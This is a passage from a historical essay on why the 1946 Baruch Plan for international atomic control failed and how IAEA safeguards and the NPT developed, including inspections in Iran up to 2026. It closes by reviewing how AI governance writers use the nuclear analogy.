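This argument is stronger than one that rests on Stalin alone, because it depends less on knowing his private intentions. Even if Stalin had been willing to trade his programme for American disarmament, Truman could not have offered disarmament on terms that Stalin would believe. Historians disagree about how much the spying mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Katherine Sibley for the view that it undermined American trust, and Gregg Herken for the opposite view. They consider Herken's book *The Winning Weapon* the most reliable history of the episode. Disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran were damaging relations anyway.

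The argument also relies on how Stalin chose between an arms race and a plan he had good reasons to dislike. Nobody offered him a plan under which the United States gave up something substantial early, so his refusal of Baruch's plan is only indirect evidence of how he would have answered a better one. The decision of August 1945 is stronger evidence, but governments sometimes bargain away weapons programmes they have started, as the United States was offering to do.

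### The case that American choices wasted a chance

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, credits Acheson with leading the effort for international control in 1946 and writes that if Acheson had succeeded, there might have been no Cold War. He blames the failure on growing tension between the United States and the Soviet Union as memories of their wartime alliance faded. Carnegie Endowment (2005) similarly calls the plan an early victim of Cold War rivalry.

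It is unclear whether distrust prevented an atomic agreement or resulted partly from the lack of one. The two governments distrusted each other partly because of the bomb, so a deal on it might have eased the tension. But they also had disputes unrelated to the bomb, which an atomic agreement would not have settled. At the London talks in 1945, for instance, Stalin wanted the Western Allies to accept the pro-Soviet governments of Romania and Bulgaria and to let him administer part of Libya.

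A more modest version of the argument concerns how the Americans negotiated. Wu criticises them for relying too much on a technical plan and too little on what the Soviets needed. The Department of Energy history confirms that although American officials disagreed about the veto, they never considered concessions on the authority or the stages. The Soviets added inspection to their proposals in November 1946 and accepted majority decisions by inspectors in December, so the history is wrong to include them when it states that neither side showed any inclination to change its position in the six months after June. If the Americans had answered those moves with a concession, they might at least have learned whether the Soviets would go further.

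Historians who criticise American policy disagree about where it went wrong. Herken emphasises officials' belief that the atomic monopoly was a source of diplomatic power, which made them reluctant to trade it away. Barton Bernstein divides the blame more evenly, and concluded in his 1974 article *The Quest for Security* that neither country was prepared to take the risks the other required for an agreement. He also observed that American scientists put far more effort in 1946 into civilian control of atomic energy at home than into examining the international plans, so the Acheson–Lilienthal Report received less criticism from its natural supporters than it needed.

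Oppenheimer made a bad impression on Truman when they first met alone, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, whose sources include Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's Oppenheimer biography, *American Prometheus*. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy, so the plan's main designer had little influence over its presentation. This probably did not prevent an agreement. Oppenheimer himself thought the plan was incompatible with the Soviet system as it stood, and by 1947 he wanted to abandon the talks.

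Secrecy within the American government probably did more harm. Zaidi and Dafoe report that a military plan of January 1946 assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. When Lilienthal told Truman the real number in 1947, Truman was visibly shocked. So American leaders had been deciding what to give up without knowing how much they had. A president who knew how small the stock was might have seen a halt in production as a small concession, or might have decided the country urgently needed more bombs.

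These criticisms show that the United States left possibilities unexplored, but not that Stalin would have agreed to any of them. The best evidence that he might have is that his delegates kept changing their terms even though the Americans offered very little in return. Goldschmidt, who took the 1947 Soviet inspection plan more seriously than most of his colleagues, still put the chance of general agreement at one in fifty.

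### Whether the offer was made to be refused

Some historians doubt that the American offer was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe report Shane Maddock's view, in *Nuclear Apartheid*, that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They present this as an alternative to the more common explanations that Baruch wanted to reduce the risk to the United States, protect private industry and put his own name on the proposal.

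A negotiator's offer is a sham if he chose the terms in order to get a refusal. He can expect a refusal without wanting one, or want an agreement but prefer a refusal to making concessions, and still be making a sincere offer.

There is good evidence that Baruch's team preferred a refusal to a compromise, and Zaidi and Dafoe find that historians largely agree on this. Baruch and his associates thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades if the Soviets turned it down. They also wanted the public to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed, because the talks had raised hopes and the public might otherwise blame the administration. In December 1946 Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year, although Gromyko had asked for more time and had just made a concession on majority voting.

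The evidence that Baruch wrote the terms to provoke a refusal is weaker. At the private meeting of 22 August, his advisers and senior officers were still working out who should hold the bombs in the last stages of the plan, which they would have had little reason to discuss in private if the terms were meant to be refused. Groves did see a benefit in a Soviet refusal, but this does not show that he or Baruch had planned for one.

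Truman's sincerity is harder to judge. In early 1946 he was interested enough to let his officials prepare a proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe find that he lost interest by the middle of the year, after he became convinced that concessions would not stop aggressive Soviet policy in places such as Turkey and Iran. He approved Baruch's terms in June, at about the time his commitment was fading. The offer may therefore have become less sincere between the consultants' draft and Baruch's presentation.

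The United States also did several things during the talks that made its offer look less sincere.

The United States kept making bombs, though slowly. Baruch had offered to stop only after controls were working, so this was consistent with his offer and is weak evidence of whether he would have kept his word. But it allowed *Pravda* to portray the offer as a way of gaining time.

The first Bikini test took place on 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, and could easily have looked like a threat to a Soviet observer. Zaidi and Dafoe instead describe the tests as one result of rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted more influence over atomic weapons. If they are right, the tests are better evidence of Truman's weak control of his government than of his intentions. But a president who cared greatly about the talks could have postponed the tests again or cancelled them.

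Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. It forbade the government to share information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country, including Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A later treaty approved by the Senate would override the act where the two conflicted, so the Baruch Plan was still possible. The act also put safeguards before sharing, as the plan did, but it gave Congress another chance to stop the process.

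The United States could ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators voted for it. Republicans, who were generally less favourable to international control than Democrats, won both houses of Congress in November 1946. Even if Gromyko had accepted the plan in December, the Senate might have rejected it. The Soviets could therefore reasonably doubt that the United States would ratify a treaty it had signed, even if they believed Truman was sincere.

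American bomb production and the Atomic Energy Act are both consistent with a sincere plan that put controls before disarmament. Baruch's hurry to hold a vote is better evidence of American intent, because he would have lost little by waiting. It suggests that by December he cared more about a public success than about an agreement. This supports the charge that the Americans had stopped negotiating seriously, but not that their offer was insincere from the start.

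### Several sufficient causes

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946. They give several groups of causes:

- The two sides faced strategic obstacles. Any order of stages favoured one of them, and inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have endangered the Soviets.
- Many powerful Americans supported international control weakly or not at all.
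- Stalin was unlikely to accept it in any form.
- Tension between the two countries was growing.
- American policymaking was confused.

If several of these causes were each enough to prevent agreement, removing one would not have produced it. If Baruch had dropped the veto clause, the Soviets would still have refused to let an international authority own their plants. If he had also dropped the demand for ownership, the two sides would still have disagreed about how much inspectors could see before the United States gave up its bombs.

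Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that the strategic obstacles contributed to the confusion in Washington and to the lack of support in both countries. This weakens their verdict somewhat, because it means the causes were not independent barriers. If a monitoring scheme could have reassured the Americans without exposing the Soviets, support might have grown on both sides, but Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine one. Their verdict depends heavily on that judgement and on the evidence about Stalin. Baruch's vanity and the confusion in Washington look much less important, because neither would have mattered if Stalin was determined to have a bomb.

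They suggest that only very different circumstances could have led to international control, and give five examples.

Agreement might have been possible if the Soviet Union had accepted a junior position. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. This scenario is somewhat plausible, since it requires only the death of a man in his mid-sixties. But after Stalin died in 1953, his successors kept building atomic weapons even as they tried to improve relations with the West. They might have decided differently in 1945, before the Soviet Union had a bomb to give up, though Beria, who was running the bomb project, would have been one of the men deciding.

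Agreement might have been possible if American and Soviet interests had conflicted less in Europe and Asia. If the Soviet Union had been less expansionist, or the United States more willing to accept its expansion, each would have had less use for the bomb. But this would have required different policies across much of the world, which atomic negotiators could not have brought about.

If the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong in both atomic and ordinary weapons, they could have made equal concessions, which would have made the sequencing dilemma easier to solve. Later history partly supports this. In May 1972, when both countries had large arsenals, they signed agreements in Moscow to limit strategic weapons. But those agreements did not abolish the arsenals, so equality may help more with a limited agreement than with international control.

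Agreement might have been possible if leaders on both sides had worried far more about a long arms race. Leaders who cared about the danger thirty years later might have accepted more risk at the start. Most American policymakers, however, looked no more than about ten years ahead and expected to keep their lead for that long. Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race either.

A successful preventive attack, or some other form of coercion, might have stopped the Soviet programme for a time, but this possibility does not show that the two governments could have reached an agreement.

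Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that an agreement would have lasted. Monitoring was difficult, and a change in domestic politics or in relations between the two countries could have led either to withdraw. A treaty that collapsed in 1950 would still have delayed some weapons, but the United States might have lost part of its lead and the Soviet Union might have revealed its mines for nothing.

The plan as offered was almost certainly unachievable. A better plan is harder to rule out because nobody tried one, but it would have required Stalin to abandon his main military project and Truman to persuade a reluctant Senate. A limited agreement had less chance in 1946 than a few years later, when both countries had atomic weapons to limit.

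### Documents that could change the argument

Pechatnov explains that Stalin and his colleagues normally discussed policy in person and wrote little down. Historians have the cables of 1945 and late 1946 because Stalin was on holiday by the Black Sea or Molotov was abroad, but they know much less about the months when both men were in Moscow. The lack of a document in which Stalin considers accepting international control is therefore weak evidence that he never considered it.

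The most useful new evidence would be a record of how Stalin and Beria's Special Committee reacted to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and Baruch's speech between March and July 1946. The committee oversaw the bomb project and apparently also helped write the Soviet delegation's instructions, so its members knew what an agreement would require the Soviet Union to give up. Molotov spent part of June and July in Paris with the other foreign ministers, and his cables with Stalin from those weeks might discuss the plan.

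If such papers contained conditions under which Stalin would slow or stop work on the bomb, they would badly weaken the argument that no plan could have succeeded. Gromyko's certainty would then count for much less, because he might not have known about those conditions. If the papers instead contained an order to keep the talks going while the scientists finished the bomb, they would suggest that the Soviet changes of 1946 to 1948 were tactical and that American concessions would have gained nothing.

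On the American side, we lack a statement of what Truman would have done if Gromyko had accepted the plan. A strategy for winning over the Senate, or a schedule for handing over the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, would show that Truman took the possibility of acceptance seriously. A private instruction to find grounds for withdrawing would support Maddock's interpretation.

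## From international ownership to IAEA safeguards

By the end of 1952 the UNAEC no longer existed and three countries had tested atomic bombs. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different plan to the UN General Assembly, later called Atoms for Peace. Countries with atomic technology would share its peaceful uses through an international agency, and no country would have to disarm first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which many writers on AI prefer to the Baruch Plan as a model, grew out of this speech. Its inspectors check plants that governments own and run, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 had thought unsafe.

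### Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower's plan centred on a bank of nuclear material. According to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a draft circulated in 1956, the main atomic powers would contribute uranium and bomb material from their stockpiles. The agency would guard this material and allocate it to peaceful projects, especially electricity for regions short of power. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small. He thought the plan's great virtue was that governments could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to set up worldwide inspection.

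The planners of 1946 had wanted to keep dangerous plants out of national hands, whereas Eisenhower wanted to spread atomic technology. He left existing arsenals alone, except for whatever the contributions might take from them. Some of his motives also had little to do with control. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, describes the speech as partly an attempt to make atomic technology respectable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from weapons.

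In April 1954 the Soviet government objected that small contributions would not reduce the amount of material going into bombs. It added, correctly, that spreading power reactors would increase the world's supply of bomb material. The Americans replied that their proposal was not a disarmament measure and that ways could be found to stop countries diverting material from power reactors. Eisenhower had not mentioned safeguards explicitly, so they entered the discussion partly because of a Soviet objection.

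### Negotiating the Statute

At first the Soviet Union would discuss the agency only alongside an unconditional promise by the great powers not to use nuclear weapons. The Americans refused, arguing that an aggressor might attack hoping that the promise would delay a nuclear response. In 1946 a similar dispute over what should come first had blocked agreement. This time the Americans could go ahead without the Soviets, and in September 1954 they announced that they would. On 29 November the Soviet government agreed to negotiate without the promise.

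David Holloway's article *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that the Soviets expected the agency to bring them political influence and scientific collaboration, and that they did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide. They also pressed for close ties between the agency and the United Nations. According to the State Department history, they wanted the Security Council to consider any question that affected a member's security, as Molotov had wanted in December 1945.

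Twelve countries, including the Soviet Union and India, drafted the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, in Washington between February and April 1956. A conference of about 80 countries adopted it in New York that October, and it came into force in July 1957.

The hardest dispute was over safeguards. The Indian delegation, under the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that they would apply to countries that needed help but not to countries with bombs. Holloway finds that the Soviet Union supported India and other developing countries on this, although it had warned about diversion in 1954. Röhrlich's research, summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*, shows that American and Soviet negotiators nevertheless sometimes understood each other strikingly well. The main division was now between countries that had the technology and countries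 that wanted to buy it.

### What remained of the 1946 plan

Three powers in the Statute resemble parts of the 1946 design.

| Power in the Statute | Idea of 1946 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Store nuclear material and supply it to members | The authority owns the fuel and leases it | The IAEA arranged some supplies, starting with Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor in 1959, but kept no fuel reserve of its own until 2019 |
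| Require a country to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium | The authority holds the stocks | Never |
| Report violations to the Security Council | Baruch's punishment, but with the veto | Several times, including Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993, and Iran in 2006 and 2026 |

The bank failed for commercial reasons. The United States was also selling reactors and fuel under direct agreements with individual countries, and buyers saw little reason to go through the IAEA.

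The power over surplus material came out of the argument with India. A country could keep the plutonium it needed for peaceful research and reactors, and the IAEA could demand the rest. If the IAEA had used this power widely, it would have held much of the world's civilian plutonium. From 1978 to 1982, governments discussed a scheme for international plutonium storage but could not agree on when a country could take its plutonium back. Japan now owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, most of it stored in Europe.

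Only the reporting power has mattered much. The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors votes on whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that the Statute requires the Board to report a violation, but that the Board has considerable freedom over when. No country can veto the Board's decisions, but the permanent members of the Security Council can veto punishment.

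### How safeguards work

A government first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of its plants. The IAEA then checks the declaration:

1. The operator keeps an account of all material that enters, leaves or remains in the plant, and the government sends reports based on it to the IAEA.
2. Inspectors compare the account with the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples for analysis.
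3. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

The basic calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900. It should have 600 left. If inspectors find 590, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing 10 kilograms. Accounting for material is easier at a power reactor, where the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, than at a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas.

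The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that is nearly ready for a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month. Safeguards can warn of a diversion but cannot physically stop it. The 1946 plan was meant to give warning a year or so before a country had enough bombs to affect a war, but a country that diverts highly enriched uranium may need only weeks or months to make a bomb.

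### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In its first decade the IAEA safeguarded only particular plants and materials, usually because a supplier required it. A country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and run another without them. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that the IAEA did not safeguard.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Every member that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised never to acquire one and agreed to safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, it kept the right to peaceful atomic energy. The five states that had exploded a device by then (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty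 set no date. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

The NPT lets any member enrich uranium or extract plutonium if it declares the work and admits inspectors, rather than reserving these dangerous activities for an international body. An enrichment plant is therefore not in itself the "red light" it would have been under the 1946 proposals.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the NPT and let inspectors visit its declared research reactors about twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had also been trying to enrich uranium secretly, at some sites the IAEA had never visited and in buildings at Iraq's main research centre that inspectors had not entered. The consultants had worried that inspections would miss a plant that worked on a new principle, but one of the methods inspectors missed in Iraq was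 electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge and which experts thought nobody would bother with any more.

Iraq had also started a crash programme in 1990 to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel between two inspections, but the war interrupted it. The case therefore exposed weaknesses in both the search for secret plants and the checks on declared material.

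The IAEA then changed its methods. Inspectors began wiping surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA used more satellite images and intelligence from governments. It also began requiring design information for a new plant as soon as the government decides to build it. The old rule required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a country could lawfully build most of an enrichment plant before telling anybody. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a country reports on activities such as uranium mining and making centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and a country that refuses it can still belong to the NPT.

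The improved methods soon produced results in North Korea. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in a quantity of less than 100 grams. The IAEA analysed samples and found that North Korea had done so several times. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. An agreement with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Inspectors had detected the violation 13 years before the test, so the failure was mainly in the response to it, as Baruch had feared.

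### Inspection in Iran

Until June 2025, Iran was among the most heavily inspected countries in the world. Inspectors were there almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. At 60 per cent, this uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would have to enrich it somewhat further to reach the usual weapons grade.

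On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran cancelled them in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

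The newest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026, is confidential, but journalists have seen it. The Business Times quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, as writing that the agency "is not able to conclude" that Iran has diverted no declared material. The IAEA does not know the location of the highly enriched uranium or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Since the summer its inspectors have seen only the power station at Bushehr. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let it inspect. In June the IAEA did not know the plant's exact location. These findings do not prove that Iran is making a bomb.

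Iran's objections resemble Stalin's. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. This month it also complained that a $20 million American reward for information on its nuclear work might tempt inspectors to spy. The timing of the attacks gives other governments a reason to fear what may follow an adverse finding, though it does not show that the IAEA helped to plan them. Grossi has proposed returning by "gradual measures", which would let each side risk less at a time.

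The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for more than a year, then did so on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association expects little action from the Council because Russia and China, both of which have vetoes, voted against the report. The Council did impose sanctions after the 2006 report, with Russian and Chinese consent, so the effect of the veto depends on relations among the great powers. The veto also did not stop the bombing. Acheson had predicted in 1946 that it would not restrain countries willing to fight. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to admit inspectors on 19 November 2026.

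Inspection has done better than the consultants expected in one respect. No country is known to have built a bomb from material taken from a declared plant while inspectors had full access. But inspectors can leave or be thrown out, and the government still has the plant, the stock and the engineers. International ownership could have prevented Iran from building up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because an international owner would have had no civilian reason to make that much. It would not have protected the Iranian plants from seizure or bombing.

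### Later attempts to share the fuel cycle

Since the 1970s, governments have occasionally returned to the idea that no single country should own an enrichment plant. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up a joint enrichment company, Urenco, under a 1970 treaty. France built a plant with partners through the company Eurodif, in which Iran bought a share under the Shah. After the 1979 revolution, Iran quarrelled with France over the investment and never received enriched uranium from Eurodif. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason for Iran to have its own plants.

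Urenco also shows a danger of sharing nuclear technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He used them for the country's bomb programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The international staff proposed in 1946 would have learned far more than Khan did, and by the 1970s uranium was so easy to find that controlling it would not have made such knowledge harmless.

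Interest in multinational ownership revived after the discovery of Iran's secret enrichment work in 2002. An expert group appointed by the IAEA examined it in February 2005, and Williams argued that year that the spirit of the Baruch Plan should inspire new limits on access to bomb material. The results were modest. Russia opened an enrichment centre at Angarsk in which other countries could buy shares without getting access to the technology. In 2019 the IAEA finally stocked its own bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The bank holds about enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy from it only if it has lost its normal supply for political reasons, and none is known to have done so.

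These schemes stayed small partly because the commercial market already supplied fuel reliably to most buyers. Countries without enrichment plants also suspected that richer countries wanted to take away a right the NPT had given them, and countries with plants mostly did not offer to hand them over. The 1946 plan would have applied to every country before national industries existed. By 2005, a similar rule would have either required some governments to give up working plants or let them keep their plants while forbidding others to build any.

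### What made the weaker system possible

One view is that the failure of 1946 made the IAEA possible because governments learned from it to ask for less. The State Department history supports this. American officials told the Soviets in 1954 that the American proposal would avoid many of the earlier obstacles to agreement, and Eisenhower's wish to begin without a complete inspection system was clearly a response to the earlier deadlock. Röhrlich similarly concludes that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

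Gromyko had already proposed inspecting national plants in 1947, a decade before the IAEA was founded. The bigger change was in who had to accept inspection. Gromyko's plan covered the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas the IAEA and the NPT did not cover either country's weapons programme. That removed the sequencing dilemma between them, since neither had to open its secret sites or disarm.

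The timing of the IAEA's creation does not fit well with the rival explanation, that the two superpowers cooperated because each could destroy the other and both therefore feared a world with more nuclear powers. The United States was much less vulnerable than the Soviet Union until the Soviets first tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, weeks after the IAEA's Statute came into force. Holloway's account of Soviet motives emphasizes influence and science, and does not depend on mutual vulnerability.

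The explanation works better for the NPT. By 1968 each superpower could devastate the other, they had come close to war over Cuba in 1962, and China had tested a bomb. The Soviet Union, which had backed India's opposition to safeguards in the 1950s, now wanted them, above all for West Germany. The failure of the Baruch Plan helps explain why Eisenhower asked for so little in 1953, but the arsenals both sides had built since then gave them a common interest in inspecting other countries.

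## How AI writers use the plan

Writers who look for a nuclear model for AI governance usually choose the IAEA over the international authority that the Baruch Plan proposed in 1946. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She names ten that discuss the IAEA as a possible model, but her account of the Baruch Plan relies mainly on three.

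Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, and followed up the references in those she found. She kept a work if it was mainly about AI risk or governance, examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. Her example search terms include "IAEA" and "atoms for peace" but not "Baruch" or "international control", so she may have found more works about later nuclear institutions than about 1946. She also reports that early studies dealt with the 1940s, while more recent ones often deal with the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties.

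Hatz finds that researchers mostly draw warnings from the plan's failure, but that some value the plan for widening the range of policies people will discuss. She describes Bohr's appeals, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan as each proposing an international monopoly on dangerous atomic work. This is wrong about Bohr, who left open how control would work. The mistake makes it look as if several people reached the idea independently, when Baruch took it from the board of consultants.

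### A design to copy

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare ways of governing technologies with military uses and look for the weaknesses of each. In one example, they report that researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Drug companies normally predict toxicity to avoid it, so the same software can serve either purpose. The consultants of 1946 called an activity dangerous if "subtle alterations" could turn it towards weapons, and by that standard much ordinary AI work would be dangerous.

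Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that controls below the national level are not enough when people gain more from a harmful act than they lose from others' disapproval. According to Hatz, they discuss two stronger arrangements. One revives the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control, which for AI could mean an international monopoly over key resources such as compute. The other, which they call NPT+, would allow limited spread of advanced AI, with rules on its use and ways of sharing the benefits.

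These arrangements put different people in charge. Under a monopoly, an international authority would hold the compute, and its members would have to agree on who votes on how it is used. Under NPT+, the governments that had advanced AI would keep it, as the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and other countries would have to trust them. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that international control would require governments to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Either arrangement would also face Acheson's objection to punishing a great power, that a vote does not make other countries willing to fight.

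The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small campaign that the activist Rufo Guerreschi convened in July 2024, is named after the 1946 proposal. In *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, Guerreschi called for a "global federal intergovernmental organization" to manage AI's risks and opportunities. Non-governmental organisations would promote it first, and states would join them later.

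By the winter of 2025–26 Guerreschi had changed his approach. He wrote in a fundraising appeal that no treaty would matter unless the United States and China both signed it, so everything depended on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. He concentrated on people who might persuade Trump to lead the effort with Xi. Part of his pitch is that Trump was born on 14 June 1946, the day Baruch gave his speech.

Guerreschi wants a treaty that reliably prevents serious misuse of AI and the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also wants it to reduce the concentration of power and wealth. Neither the announcement nor the appeal sets out who would vote in the new organisation or how it would punish a violator. He refers readers to a memo of more than 350 pages for the strategy and the treaty-making process. In 1946 almost every government endorsed the aim of keeping atomic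 energy peaceful, but the talks failed over ownership, inspection, voting and the order of concessions.

Guerreschi's treaty also treats the most dangerous work differently from the original plan. The authority proposed in 1946 would have done research on bombs, whereas a treaty that prevents superintelligence would ban everyone, presumably including the new organisation, from doing the equivalent work. Here the treaty is closer to the prohibition that the consultants rejected.

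Guerreschi lists five prominent people who he claims have called for or endorsed the Baruch Plan as a model for AI, none of whom belongs to the coalition. Some of his own descriptions are weaker than that claim. He quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calling the plan "an important avenue to explore". He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested it. He says only that Ian Hogarth, of the British government's AI Safety Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom referred to it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* recounts the plan as history, in a discussion of how a country with a decisive technological lead might use that lead.

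### A failure to learn from

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argued in a 2025 report for RAND, an American research organisation, that the Soviet Union refused the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the NPT, which they think became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

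The American order of stages gave the Soviets good reason to see the plan this way. But Stalin ordered a bomb before there was an American plan to refuse, so fairer terms might not have been enough. The NPT also complicates the warning, because most of the world joined it even though it locked in the lead of five countries. Many of those that joined had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. India, which could build one, stayed out. The warning therefore applies most strongly to a rival that believes it can catch up.

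*Cold War to Code War* (2024), an essay by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, focuses on national sovereignty. ControlAI argues that the plan's failure shows how strongly governments resist giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would be best for humanity. The group would start with smaller measures, as the superpowers did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that led to the Moscow agreements of 1972. Those agreements relied less on inspectors because each side could check the other's missiles with its own satellites and other instruments. For AI, ControlAI suggests shared technical standards, shared code and outside audits. A more ambitious international organisation could follow, and it would fund beneficial uses of AI to give every member a stake in it.

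SALT is good evidence that rivals can start small, and Bush's plan of 1945 relied on the same idea. But by 1972 each superpower had a large arsenal and could observe much of the other's by satellite. ControlAI also calls the surrender of power in arms control "largely symbolic", which is hard to reconcile with Soviet fears that inspectors would show the Americans where to attack. A problem with the suggestion to share code is that a government behind in AI might value it as a way to get knowledge from its rivals, just as Stalin valued scientific exchange as a way to get knowledge out of the United States.

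Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, doubts that governments want an international AI agency. He wrote that there was "no appetite" for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, which is much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. The UN Secretary-General had welcomed the idea of an AI agency in 2023, but the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024, did not mention one. In it, they asked only for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's work on AI using existing resources. Chesterman does not object to an agency in general, since he argued for one in 2021.

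He adds that international organisations like the UN are badly suited to dealing directly with private companies, and often oppose doing so. This problem hardly arose in 1946, because the American government owned Oak Ridge and Hanford and Baruch could offer to hand them over. A president who made a similar offer today would first have to obtain the AI systems from companies.

The lack of appetite may not last. In September 1945 Truman's cabinet was divided over whether to approach the Soviet Union, and nine months later the United States had an official plan. Guerreschi cites a finding that 77 per cent of American voters support a strong international AI treaty, though in one passage the figure seems to cover only voters who fear losing control of AI. This finding is not directly comparable with most Americans' opposition to sharing atomic secrets in 1945, because people can support a treaty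 without having considered what their country would give up for it.

Chesterman also thinks the comparison with atomic energy has obvious limits. Nuclear energy depends on well-defined techniques and specific materials, while AI is a vague term for something with very wide uses. Atomic bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, but AI weapons may be neither.

Röhrlich agrees that simple analogies mislead, but she questions the common claim that atomic energy has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose because governments disagreed about where the line was. The dispute over denaturing in 1946 supports her. AI negotiators should therefore expect to argue about the line, and the lack of an obvious one is not a reason to give up. But the negotiators of 1946 were dealing with uranium, a physical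 material that could be counted and guarded, and whether AI has an equivalent is a separate question.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) raise a more practical objection in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that nuclear comparisons inflate expectations and distract people from rules for particular sectors. This is a reasonable concern, since attention is scarce. In 1946, however, the campaign over domestic atomic law took up much of the American scientists' time, leaving them less for international control.

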